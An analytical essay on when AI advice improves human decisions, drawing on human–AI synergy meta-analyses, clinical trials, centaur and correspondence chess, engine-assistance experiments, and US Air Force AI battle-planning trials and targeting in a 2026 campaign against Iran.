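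The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. If that gap is real, physicians with access to the model gained about an eighth of the improvement available to them. The comparison with the model alone was exploratory, and written cases leave out most of what a doctor learns from examining a patient. Even so, the trial is strong evidence that people can have access to a good adviser and still miss most of the benefit.

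Later results are mixed. In another randomised trial, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Those using GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (2.7 to 10.2) than those without it, but took about two minutes longer per case. The extra time would matter more in a contest where the faster side wins than in a clinic with time to spare.

Newer studies suggest that AI advice mainly helps people who know less. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), suggestions from newer models helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but made no difference to specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit, and prompting the models to reason at greater length did not restore it. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026),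 a randomised trial, also found a benefit for students. The novices in the Diplomacy experiment also improved a great deal with advice. If this pattern is general, AI advice does more to narrow the gap between weak and strong competitors than to improve the strongest.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled the medical studies and found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone. It also found no overall time saving, although only three studies measured time. In September 2026, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* still described the evidence that language models improve physicians' performance as mixed.

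Much of this evidence is about models well behind the current ones, because recruiting doctors and publishing a trial takes longer than releasing a new model. Better models will probably give larger gains over unassisted doctors. But the formula gives no reason to expect synergy as well, since a stronger model leaves the doctor fewer mistakes to catch.

### Why people misjudge advice

Vaccaro and colleagues attribute over-reliance to people treating the AI's suggestion as a strong guideline and no longer looking for further information, and under-reliance to a dislike or distrust of automation. As in the worked example, one person can make both errors, because both come from not knowing which answers to trust.

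The timing of the advice may contribute to over-reliance. Berger and colleagues report that participants saw the AI's output while they were still deciding in 236 of the 370 comparisons. In only 114 did they answer first and then have the chance to revise. Someone who sees the advice first may never form an independent opinion to weigh against it. This order also makes over-reliance difficult to measure, since no one knows what the person would have answered without the advice.

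Most participants also had little chance to learn how good the adviser was. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were correct. Without that feedback, a person cannot discover that the AI is excellent at one kind of case and poor at another. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that organisations also tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and the article recommends randomised comparisons of people, AI and the two together.

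Advising people to trust AI more generally means they reject less good advice but follow more bad advice, and advising them to trust it less mostly does the reverse. In the worked example, following both good and bad advice ten percentage points more often raises accuracy from 87.4% to 89.4%, while following both ten points less often lowers it to 85.4%. When the AI is clearly stronger, always following its advice is more accurate than moderate scepticism, so a competitor who cares only about average accuracy has a reason to stop exercising judgement. A remedy can justify keeping the person on accuracy alone only if it widens the gap between how often they follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice.

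### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Explanations are the most popular remedy, because seeing the AI's reasons is supposed to help a person spot faulty ones. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference to synergy (g = −0.25 with them and −0.21 without). The 2026 update found larger gains over unassisted people when the AI gave explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as exploratory, because the experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways.

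Berger and colleagues offer a possible reason for the disagreement. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer afterwards. When people received explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people received both, the combination tended to do better (g = +0.3, interval −0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. They conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against results.

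Giving people feedback is a promising way to improve how they combine their judgement with an AI's, but the evidence for it is weak. None of the experiments randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have used easier tasks or better-suited AI. In three datasets that recorded every answer, participants learned over time to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. But learning to defer to a stronger AI only brings the pair's performance closer to the AI's. Feedback must also arrive soon enough to be useful. An image classifier's mistake can be discovered within seconds, whereas a government may wait years to learn whether its strategy was sound, and even then may not know what the alternative would have achieved.

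Showing the AI's confidence has had similar results. The average loss was smaller with a confidence display (−0.12) than without one (−0.29), but the difference was not statistically significant. Li and Steyvers's work suggests that a display should help only if the AI tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and a pooled average mixes AI systems that do this well with others that do it badly. They also cite a 2025 study in which language models helped people tell right answers from wrong ones by putting their uncertainty into words.

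The person and the AI can also divide the work instead of both judging the whole question. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis tried this. In one, physical therapists corrected the features on which an AI based its assessment of a patient, and accuracy reached 93%, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, people edited AI-drafted summaries, and the results were worse than the summaries people wrote unaided. The 2026 update found that experiments that divided the work showed larger gains over unassisted people, and better results relative to whichever of the two did better alone, though again these experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

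In the third experiment, by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI predicted whether it or the person was more likely to classify each image correctly. It labelled the images on which it predicted it would do better and passed the rest to the person. Together they reached 84% accuracy, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. The person never sees any advice, so they cannot rely on it too much or too little. Instead, the design delegates some of the decisions to the AI, along with the choice of which cases the person decides.

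## Chess players with computer help

Chess meets most of the conditions for a fair test of AI advice. Players have competed with computer advice since 1998, and in that time engines have gone from rivalling the world champion to far surpassing him. But in most of these contests both sides had computers, so the results can show only how much a person adds to an engine. Evidence of how much engines improve human play comes from only a few small studies.

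### Advanced and freestyle chess

In 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The next year he played a match in León, Spain, in which both players could consult a computer, and León hosted similar "advanced chess" events for leading players until 2002. According to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), Kasparov argued that human intuition and machine calculation together often produced stronger play than either top grandmasters or computers alone. The León matches could not test this because nobody in them faced a computer playing by itself.

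Freestyle chess allowed any combination of people and machines, so entrants could play unaided, let an engine play alone, or compete as a centaur, a human working with an engine. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online freestyle tournaments, the PAL/CSS events, between 2005 and 2008. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) report in *Modeling the Centaur* that centaurs consistently finished first, although engines were already stronger than any human player.

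The most famous winner was ZackS, in June 2005. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the team as two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with US ratings of 1685 and 1398. They used three computers and four engines. In the final they won 2½–1½ against the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a colleague rated above 2600, who also had computers. Some of their opponents were rated 1,000 points higher than they were. Without computers, the amateurs could expect to score about 0.3% of the points at that gap.

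A four-game final is weak evidence, but ZackS had already come through a qualifier and beaten other grandmaster teams. In a 2017 talk quoted in *The Rise and Fall*, Kasparov drew the general lesson from freestyle chess that a weak player with a machine and a good process beats both a powerful machine alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process. The process includes choosing which engines to use, comparing their answers and deciding which positions to spend more time on.

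There is better evidence that strong chess players lose their usual advantage when everyone has an engine. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players' results in ordinary, centaur and engine-only tournaments. Chess skill predicted results only in ordinary tournaments. Some people still did persistently better than others, even in engine-only tournaments, where they could only choose, tune and manage the program. This ability was unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess skill. If the same holds in business or politics, AI advice may change which people succeed.

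### Scoring the freestyle games with a later engine

Kasparov's other claim, that centaurs play better than engines alone, is the one about synergy. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, examined it in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He used Stockfish 4, an engine released in August 2013, to analyze the freestyle games and thousands of games between engines, searching each position to a depth of 19 half-moves.

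Regan calculated how often each player's moves in each event matched Stockfish's first choice. He also calculated the average error, which is how much worse Stockfish rated the player's moves than its own choices, in fractions of a pawn. In another version of this measure, he scaled each error to the balance of the position, because people make larger errors when one side is well ahead.

He then ranked 850 freestyle performances together with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. If the two groups had played equally well, each would have filled about half of the top places. Freestyle players took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how well their moves matched Stockfish's, but slightly fewer than half of the top places when ranked by lowest average error.

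The measures may disagree partly because of the positions that people steer towards. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, found that centaur games contained more forcing positions, in which one move is clearly better than the rest. Strong players usually find such moves. By the paper's model, a player rated 3050 would pick the analysing engine's first choice 65.0% of the time in positions from freestyle finals, but 59.5% of the time in positions from engine games. In quieter positions, several moves are often about equally good, so an engine can differ from Stockfish's choice and lose almost nothing. Part of the freestyle players' lead in matching moves may therefore come from playing easier positions.

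Regan names several possible biases. The first version of his study, from 2010, judged moves with the engine Rybka 3, although many freestyle teams had relied on earlier versions of Rybka. He switched to Stockfish because only its ancestor, Glaurung, existed at the time of the tournaments. Some of his other rankings include engines from the five years after the last PAL/CSS event, which puts the freestyle teams at a disadvantage. He also rarely ran Stockfish for more than 20 seconds on a move, far less time than the players had. Regan argues that its evaluations still distinguish better play from worse over many moves, even if some individual evaluations are wrong.

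The 2014 paper converted the quality of the moves into estimated Elo ratings:

| Games | All moves | Up to move 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Finals of three freestyle tournaments, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 3056 |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3096 |

Over all moves, the freestyle finalists were 121 points ahead of the engines of their day, for an expected score of about 0.67. But the engines' games lasted much longer, and if only the first 60 moves are counted, the lead shrinks to 56 points, for an expected score of 0.58.

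The human players may not account for all of this lead. The finalists were the best ten teams in each tournament, and by most accounts the best teams consulted several engines. In the matches between engines, each program ran on a single processor core. A team with more computing power and several engines to choose from could have outplayed a single engine even if its human member had contributed nothing else.

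Regan and colleagues conclude that the centaurs' advantage had disappeared by 2013. But their table compares teams from 2008 with engines from 2013, so it shows that five years of progress in software and hardware improved the engines' play about as much as the teams had in 2008. Testing whether centaurs still had an edge would require giving the teams the newer engines too.

### The 2014 Freestyle Battle

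In a thirty-player online tournament that began in February 2014, centaurs (humans playing with the help of up-to-date engines) faced engines playing alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13 of their 96 games against engines, as the tournament's director, Arno Nickel, reports in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). That is a score of 56%, or a lead of about 40 Elo points.

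The centaurs were lucky to play White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and about 44% with Black, so they would have scored about 54% if they had played each colour equally often, a lead of roughly 30 rating points. Chance could also explain part of the result. If both sides were equally strong, the wins would split 24 to 13 or more unevenly about one time in ten.

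Hardware also seems to have mattered. Two participants from Abu Dhabi ran a private engine on machines with 16 or 20 processor cores. Against centaurs, this engine won four games, lost four and drew 22. Centaurs scored 58% against the other engines, so their advantage may have depended partly on facing weaker computers. A preliminary analysis by Regan and colleagues also found that centaurs in this tournament did not clearly play better moves than 2014 engines playing alone.

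Nickel thinks centaurs gained most from choosing promising openings and long-term strategies, comparing engines whose recommendations differed, and aiming for positions that the opposing engine handled badly. But people also made operating errors and used up time, and an engine playing alone could keep calculating without interruption while its opponent was thinking.

In one game, Erdogan Günes passed up a winning queen check because several engines rated it no better than a draw, and he exchanged pieces into an equal ending instead. While Günes was thinking, his opponent, William Fuller, had noticed the check because one of Fuller's engines was analyzing it. In later tests, Stockfish needed about three minutes to find the win, while Houdini needed 80 minutes to show even a slight advantage. Günes relied too much on his engines, but a person without engines would have been even less likely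 to see the win, because it depended on a rook sacrifice whose benefit appears only about ten moves later.

### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and play from home. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines, and they have time to do whatever they can to improve on the computer's choices. The long time limits also remove most of the disadvantage of being slower than a computer.

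Jon Edwards, an American player, won the 32nd world correspondence chess championship in 2022. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he writes that he finished with only two more wins than losses, and that one of the wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the 5th championship, in the 1960s, with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards won a North American tournament in 1996 with nine more wins than losses.

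Before the latest engines, Edwards won some games through opening research. In one, he reached a position where a published opening guide recommended castling. Engines of the time also chose castling because it kept an extra pawn, but the resulting ending was a draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning ending too far ahead for the engines to calculate. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with another prepared move, which he describes as inspired by a human and confirmed by a computer. Engines and people had missed it because it appeared to lose a piece.

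Edwards considers slow manoeuvres perhaps the main hope left for human players. His best example of such long-term planning is his game against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final. Edwards saw that he could win if Black's b-pawn advanced far enough, and he spent dozens of moves manoeuvring to force it forward. After it had advanced one square, he believed he could force it to advance again, but this would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which allows a player to claim a draw. He tried another plan, and Osipov held the draw.

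Winning has since become even harder. In the 33rd final, which ended in August 2025, 126 of the 136 games were drawn. The other ten were won only because one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, died during the tournament (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Ten people share the title. The ICCF could not find 17 qualified players willing to enter the 34th final, which started in December 2024 with 15.

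Organisers are now trying to distinguish between draws. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the share of draws in many correspondence tournaments at around 98%. In November 2025 he started a 13-player tournament to test a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. The winner of a game gets 5 points and the loser gets 0. In a draw, a side that finishes with more material (pieces worth more in total) gets 3 points and the other gets 1; otherwise each side gets 2. Better play could therefore earn extra points even when it doesn't lead to checkmate. The ICCF also discussed a new tiebreak rule at its 2023 congress.

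If 98% of games are draws, even a player who won every decisive game would score only 51%, a lead of about 7 Elo points. The differences between well-equipped correspondence players have therefore almost disappeared. This doesn't mean a person adds nothing, because both players in each game have engines and choose their own moves. If every finalist improved on the engine by the same amount, the games would still end in draws.

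### Did the person become a liability?

Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen presented centaur chess as a model for how people would work with computers. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, considers this irresponsible, because engines were bound to keep improving. In his view, the centaur era in chess lasted barely a decade, after which the person did more harm than good.

Good evidence supports the first part of his claim. The centaurs' lead over engines was small and uncertain by 2014, and in the correspondence games of the 2020s even experts with days to think could rarely find a winning improvement. Edwards's opening discovery in 2017 suggests that human research remained useful for somewhat longer than Gwern allows. But a player can do such research before the game and load the results into an engine's opening book, a stored set of prepared moves. The engines that played alone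 in 2014 already had books that people had prepared, so a person could contribute without choosing any moves during the game.

"Liability" is a stronger claim than "no benefit", because it means that the centaur plays worse than the same engine would alone. This could plausibly happen if the player enters the wrong move, runs short of time, or overrules the engine on a mistaken hunch. The clerical error that gave Edwards one of his wins is a small example. A careful correspondence player can avoid most of these losses by accepting the engine's move whenever in doubt. None of the tournaments measured how often players wrongly overruled an engine.

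Settling the question would require a match between a centaur and the same engine playing alone, with identical hardware, time limits and opening books, and alternating colours. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, likewise argues that a test of synergy needs scores for the person, the engine and the team. None of the tournaments above had these controls.

The match would also have to run to hundreds of slow games, which few people would want to play. If 60% of the games were drawn, as in the centaurs' games against engines in 2014, a score of 54% would be two standard errors above an even result after about 250 games. If 95% were drawn, a score of 51% would reach that threshold after about 500.

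Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated a chess player with computer help by pairing Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. Their version of Maia plays at a rating of about 1900. When the two programs selected different moves, a "manager" program chose between them. Each team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish.

| Who chose the moves | Score with equal partners |
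|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Manager that picked at random | Between the two |
| Strong chess engine as manager | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Manager trained on the team's own results | 0.54 |
| Manager that could simulate how the game would continue | 0.80 |

When Maia and Leela were about equally strong, a team with a good manager clearly outperformed either partner alone. Choosing between them at random gave a score between the partners' own, as the formula for following advice at random predicts. The manager that learned from the team's results also did better than the strong chess engine, even though it never saw the suggested moves. Learning which partner to trust in which position was apparently more useful than additional chess knowledge.

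Shoresh and Loewenstein then paired Maia with increasingly strong versions of Leela. The practical managers still gained a little over Leela alone when Leela was moderately stronger, but they gained nothing with the two strongest versions. The manager that simulated the rest of the game still did better than those versions alone, so Maia, the human-like player, sometimes had a better move. But to identify those moves, that manager needed access to the opponent's program, which no real player has. A person who is much weaker than the engine may therefore sometimes have a better move without being able to tell when.

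The simulation supports Gwern's claim that synergy has been lost more strongly than the claim that the person is a liability. It also leaves out most of what Nickel and Edwards say people do, because Maia chooses one move at a time and cannot prepare an opening or pursue a forty-move plan.

### How much a few engine moves help

Help from an engine improves a person's chess far more than help from a person improves an engine's. Most chess tournaments ban engines for this reason, and studies of cheating provide the most direct evidence of how much engines help players.

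In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two copies of Stockfish play each other at a rating of 1500, roughly the level of someone past the beginner stage. A third copy, at full strength with a rating of 3190, could replace a few of White's moves with better ones. Each average in the paper comes from a million games.

| Engine moves per game | Score with randomly timed help | Score with well-timed help |
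|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.91 |

The best results for one and two moves of help come from a method that estimates, at each point in the game, how much a strong move would improve the final result if the weak players then continued by themselves. It also estimates how much the player could gain by saving the help for later. The strong engine helps only if the gain from helping now exceeds the gain from waiting by a margin that Keren tuned on test games. The results for three and four moves come from a simpler rule based only on how much the move improves the current position, so a better method might raise them.

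Computer help on one well-timed move adds about 140 Elo points to a weak player's strength, while help on one randomly chosen move adds almost nothing. Even help on five random moves raises the score only to 0.585, which is less than one well-timed move achieves. Random help often makes no difference because the weak player would have found a good move anyway.

People would probably gain less than the weak engines did, because they are worse at winning from a good position. Keren compared the engines with human games at the same rating level on the chess site Lichess and found that people scored about 0.08 less on average from similar advantages. Subtracting this from the engines' score gives an expected score of about 0.63 for a person with one well-timed move, equivalent to a rating lead of roughly 90 points. This estimate comes from engine games, and Keren has not yet tested the method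 on people.

In these games, the strong engine decides when to help, and the player always follows it. Players therefore never have to decide when to ask for help or whether to trust it, the problems that limited gains in many experiments with human participants. A commander might see similar gains from an adviser who speaks up only at critical moments, but might not if the commander has to know when to ask.

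A small experiment with people shows another drawback. *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters* describes an online tournament that David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist, ran for eight players of varied strength, who each had 20 minutes plus 20 seconds per move. Its main purpose was to produce games for a later study on spotting cheats. Before each round, Smerdon told some of the players that they would receive engine suggestions at critical moments.

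The suggested moves improved the quality of play, but players who expected them played worse on their other moves. Pedro Pinhata reports in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals* that Smerdon attributes this to distraction and some guilt. An executive with a legitimate adviser has no reason to feel guilty, but could still be distracted while waiting for advice. Players who believed they had faced a cheat did worse in that game and for the rest of the tournament, and many reported feeling powerless. In a real contest, this decline in opponents' play would add to the assisted side's advantage.

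Pinhata gives no figure for the overall gain, and eight players are too few to estimate it precisely. *Cheating in Online Chess (Part II)* describes a closer comparison, in which 24 strong Spanish players played with no engine, with an engine throughout the game, or with restricted help. That study was qualitative and also very small.

Unrestricted engine advice gives a chess player a decisive advantage, provided that the player follows it. If a 1500-rated player copied every move from the 3190-rated engine, their expected score against another 1500-rated player would be above 0.999 under the Elo formula. The formula is less reliable at such large rating gaps, but the assisted player would almost certainly win.

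### Winning from a worse position

An adviser's help might still be useless to a side that starts with far fewer resources. In odds games, the stronger player begins without one or more pieces, so the results can be used to measure how much missing material better decisions can offset. A rook is the most valuable piece after the queen, and for decades chess players assumed that a master with an extra rook would beat any computer in a slow game.

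On 29 November 2025, 19 players in Jerusalem played against versions of the chess engine Leela built for odds games. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, and were offered prize money for wins and draws. Leela played at blitz speed, in up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of the 31 games it started without a rook. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, so its 71% score corresponds to a rating of 2321 even with the missing rook.

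The five people who beat Leela had to play almost perfectly. Each scored at least 97% accuracy on Lichess's measure, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. The winners tended to simplify into endgames where their extra rook was decisive, while Leela usually won by keeping the position complicated until its opponent overlooked something.

Leela's developers estimate that a slow game in which Leela starts without a rook would be fair against a human rated about 2400, the level of an international master. If Leela starts without a knight, a fair opponent would be a strong grandmaster, rated about 2600. These are the developers' own estimates, based on a small number of games, and many of the players were teenagers or young adults whose ratings may have lagged behind their ability. If so, Leela did better than its performance rating suggests.

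Time pressure increases the program's advantage over people. In blitz games with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move, it started without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50. It won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9, which corresponds to a rating of 2909. That is nearly 600 points higher than its rating in slow games, because people play much worse when they have to hurry.

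Leela chose its own moves in all these games, so they compare AI alone with unassisted people. A person who relayed Leela's moves would get the same results in slow games, but might lose time in blitz. The size of the handicap Leela can overcome also depends on how well its training fits the task. Its developers trained it for games with missing pieces, and because feedback was exact and easy to get, they could let it play more than a million odds games against people online. A general who starts a war with half the enemy's forces has no adviser with that much practice in a comparable situation.

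## Speed and volume of options in military decisions

The military case for AI advice relies on putting an enemy's staff under time pressure, which also makes people play chess much worse. If one side can see what is happening, choose a response and act before the other side has finished planning, the slower side's plans no longer fit the situation. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, called this cycle the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). The faster side can "effectively lap the slower decision-makers", according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

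The other claimed benefit is a larger number of options. A commander with ten workable plans can switch to another if the first fails, and the enemy has more to prepare for.

### From sensor data to a ranked list

Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describe two American systems that work in much the same way. Put together, the steps are:

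1. The software collects radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted messages, and combines them into one picture of the battlefield.
2. It picks out things that someone could act on and recommends actions. For an enemy radar, these might be to destroy it, jam it or fly around it.
3. It ranks the aircraft, missiles, jammers or cyber units that could carry out each action.
4. It adds the support that each choice needs, such as tankers and escorts, and works out routes and timing. The result is a course of action, a plan that a commander can accept or reject.
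5. The commander chooses. After a strike, the software reads the damage reports and draws up a new list of targets.

The software receives the commander's intent, a short text stating what the operation should achieve, along with tables of what each weapon can do. Someone still has to turn a phrase such as "keep the airfield open at low risk" into criteria the software can use to rank options. Those criteria limit the commander's choice, much as an AI system's shortlist limits a manager choosing a supplier.

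This method produces many options with little effort. Three possible actions, four suitable weapons for each and five routes make 60 plans, even without varying the timing.

### The Air Force's trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams had about two weeks to build AI tools for one part of a battle staff's work.

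In the first trial, a mixed staff of Americans and Canadians worked through a combat scenario by their usual methods, and then through a similar one with the tools. With the tools they made decisions about seven times faster, dealt with twice as many problems and found three times as many valid solutions, according to the Air Force's initial analysis. The tools made about as many errors as people did. This trial made the comparison that the competition argument depends on, between AI-assisted and unassisted people. But the staff used the tools on their second attempt, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The two effects would have been separated if half the staff had started with the tools.

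The second trial involved choosing a weapon for an already identified target. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). That is about 400 times as many plans per minute. Claude also said that some of the plans would not have worked. His example was infrared-guided weapons proposed for cloudy weather (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*), the kind of mistake a hurried reviewer could easily miss.

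The official account is more favourable. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true, because people also propose plans that would fail. In one case only 70% of the recommendations were valid, though one adjustment to the algorithm would have raised that above 90%.

Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, each problem would have about 90 bad solutions mixed in with the good ones. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours to read all 300. Extra options are therefore useful only if the software also ranks them well.

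### The third trial's headline numbers

Six companies and one Air Force team supplied tools for the third trial, in September 2025, and military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The problems ranged from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled navy ship. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the tools produced plans in under a minute, while people took around 19 minutes. The Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's plans to be viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the people's plans.

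The 97% is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% is for strong and weak human planners combined. Picking the best tool after the plans are scored inflates its result. If seven tools each had a true rate of 85%, and the graders scored 30 plans from each, the top score would average about 93% through luck alone. An air force would sensibly buy the best tool, but a fair comparison would then be with the best human staff.

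The human planners also worked at a disadvantage, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One airman had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and people forgot or misremembered parts of them under pressure. The company behind the best tool had converted all the spreadsheets and text into a form its software could use, so the tool's time of under a minute excludes a good deal of human preparation. But tired people also face unfamiliar problems in real wars, and a staff that struggles under those conditions needs help.

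The larger weakness is that the Air Force scored its own trial and neither account describes an enemy who reacted, so a plan could count as valid and still lose. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

These headline figures also compare AI alone with unassisted people. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams will outperform any person or machine working independently. Testing this prediction of synergy would require a third figure, for the plans that people finished with the tools' help. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. However,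 the best tool was already at 97%, so a person could add at most three percentage points and could lose more by changing sound plans.

### Joining the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force combined all three functions in a two-week trial called MASH. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, each simulation ran three tools from different teams, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that with the tool it could complete five or six in that time.

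This is one officer's impression, and his team had a week of practice in between. The developers also sat behind the operators and changed the tools in response to their complaints. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was still under way, but early trends showed much faster decisions.

The gain in speed looks very different when people remain part of the process:

| Trial | What the figure compares | Gain in speed |
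|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Staff with the tools and without them | About 7 times |
| MASH | One team with the tools and without them | 5 or 6 times |
| DASH 3 | AI tools and people | At least 19 times |
| DASH 2 | AI tools and people | About 400 times |

The tasks differed, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but they fit the pattern expected if human work accounts for most of the time left once a machine does the drafting.

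### The time it takes to check a plan

Suppose an AI drafts a plan in one minute and an officer needs five minutes to review it. The plan is ready in six minutes, compared with 19 for a plan written by people and not reviewed. The review therefore reduces the gain in speed from nineteenfold to about threefold. Even an instant draft would raise the gain only to 3.8, because the review would still take five minutes. If the officer would also have spent five minutes reviewing the plan written by people, the gain is fourfold (24/6).

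| Time for review | Total time | Gain over 19 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6 minutes | 3.2 times |
| 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 6.3 times |
| 1 minute | 2 minutes | 9.5 times |
| None | 1 minute | 19 times |

The same limit applies to planning as a whole. In the Air Force's scheme, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute. If every step took 19 minutes, cutting one to a minute would shorten the process by only 7%.

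Once drafting takes a minute, review is the main thing left to cut from this step. How much a commander gains by cutting it depends on how quickly the situation changes. Assume that events which ruin a plan arrive at random, once every m minutes on average. A plan that takes t minutes to prepare is then still usable when it is ready with probability:

P = e^(−t/m)

| Average time between such events | 19 minutes, no AI | 6 minutes, AI and review | 1 minute, AI without review |
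|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2% | 30% | 82% |
| 30 minutes | 53% | 82% | 97% |
| 1 day | 98.7% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

Skipping the review lets a military use far more plans in time during a missile raid, when the situation changes every few minutes, but it gains almost nothing when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years. A military that uses the same fast procedure in both cases gives up its checks on strikes against the building for little benefit.

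Officers also miss more mistakes when they review plans faster. Suppose 10% of the AI's plans contain a serious error, and a five-minute review catches 80% of these errors while a one-minute review catches 30%. If drafting takes another minute per plan, an officer who reviews each plan for five minutes handles ten plans an hour and misses an average of 0.2 bad ones. An officer who reviews each plan for one minute handles 30 and misses 2.1. The number of sound plans triples, but the number of missed bad plans rises about tenfold. A headquarters that measures its performance by targets struck will notice the increase in sound plans much sooner than the increase in bad ones.

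Hiring more reviewers can solve the problem of volume. Reviewing a thousand targets at five minutes each takes about 83 hours, which roughly ten people could cover in an eight-hour shift. Extra reviewers help less with urgent decisions, because each plan still has to wait for its own review.

### Maven in the war with Iran

American forces used AI on a large scale in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Their main tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that used computer vision to sort drone footage. By the time of the war, Maven could identify targets and suggest which unit should strike them, with what munitions and from what angle. Since late 2024 it had also included Anthropic's language model Claude. The government later barred Anthropic from military work after the company refused to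 help with autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and recruited OpenAI and others to replace it. Defense One (2026) cites reports that planners also used Claude for the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in Iran in the first 38 days of the campaign, or about 340 a day, including over 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI helped leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react". An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) thought strikes at this speed and volume would have been impossible, or almost impossible, without AI.

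The most specific claim of a benefit concerns warnings to pilots. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators that people had needed 20 to 30 minutes to pass top-secret intelligence about Iranian threats to a cockpit. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that AI tools lowered the intelligence's classification and delivered it in two or three seconds. Conley said the command had data indicating that this had saved many aircraft.

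The claim is plausible, because a warning about a missile battery soon goes out of date. It is also an example of delegation for speed. Conley described people as "on the loop", supervising the process instead of taking part in every step. But the claim comes from the command that built the tool, and it depends on an estimate of how many aircraft Iran would otherwise have shot down.

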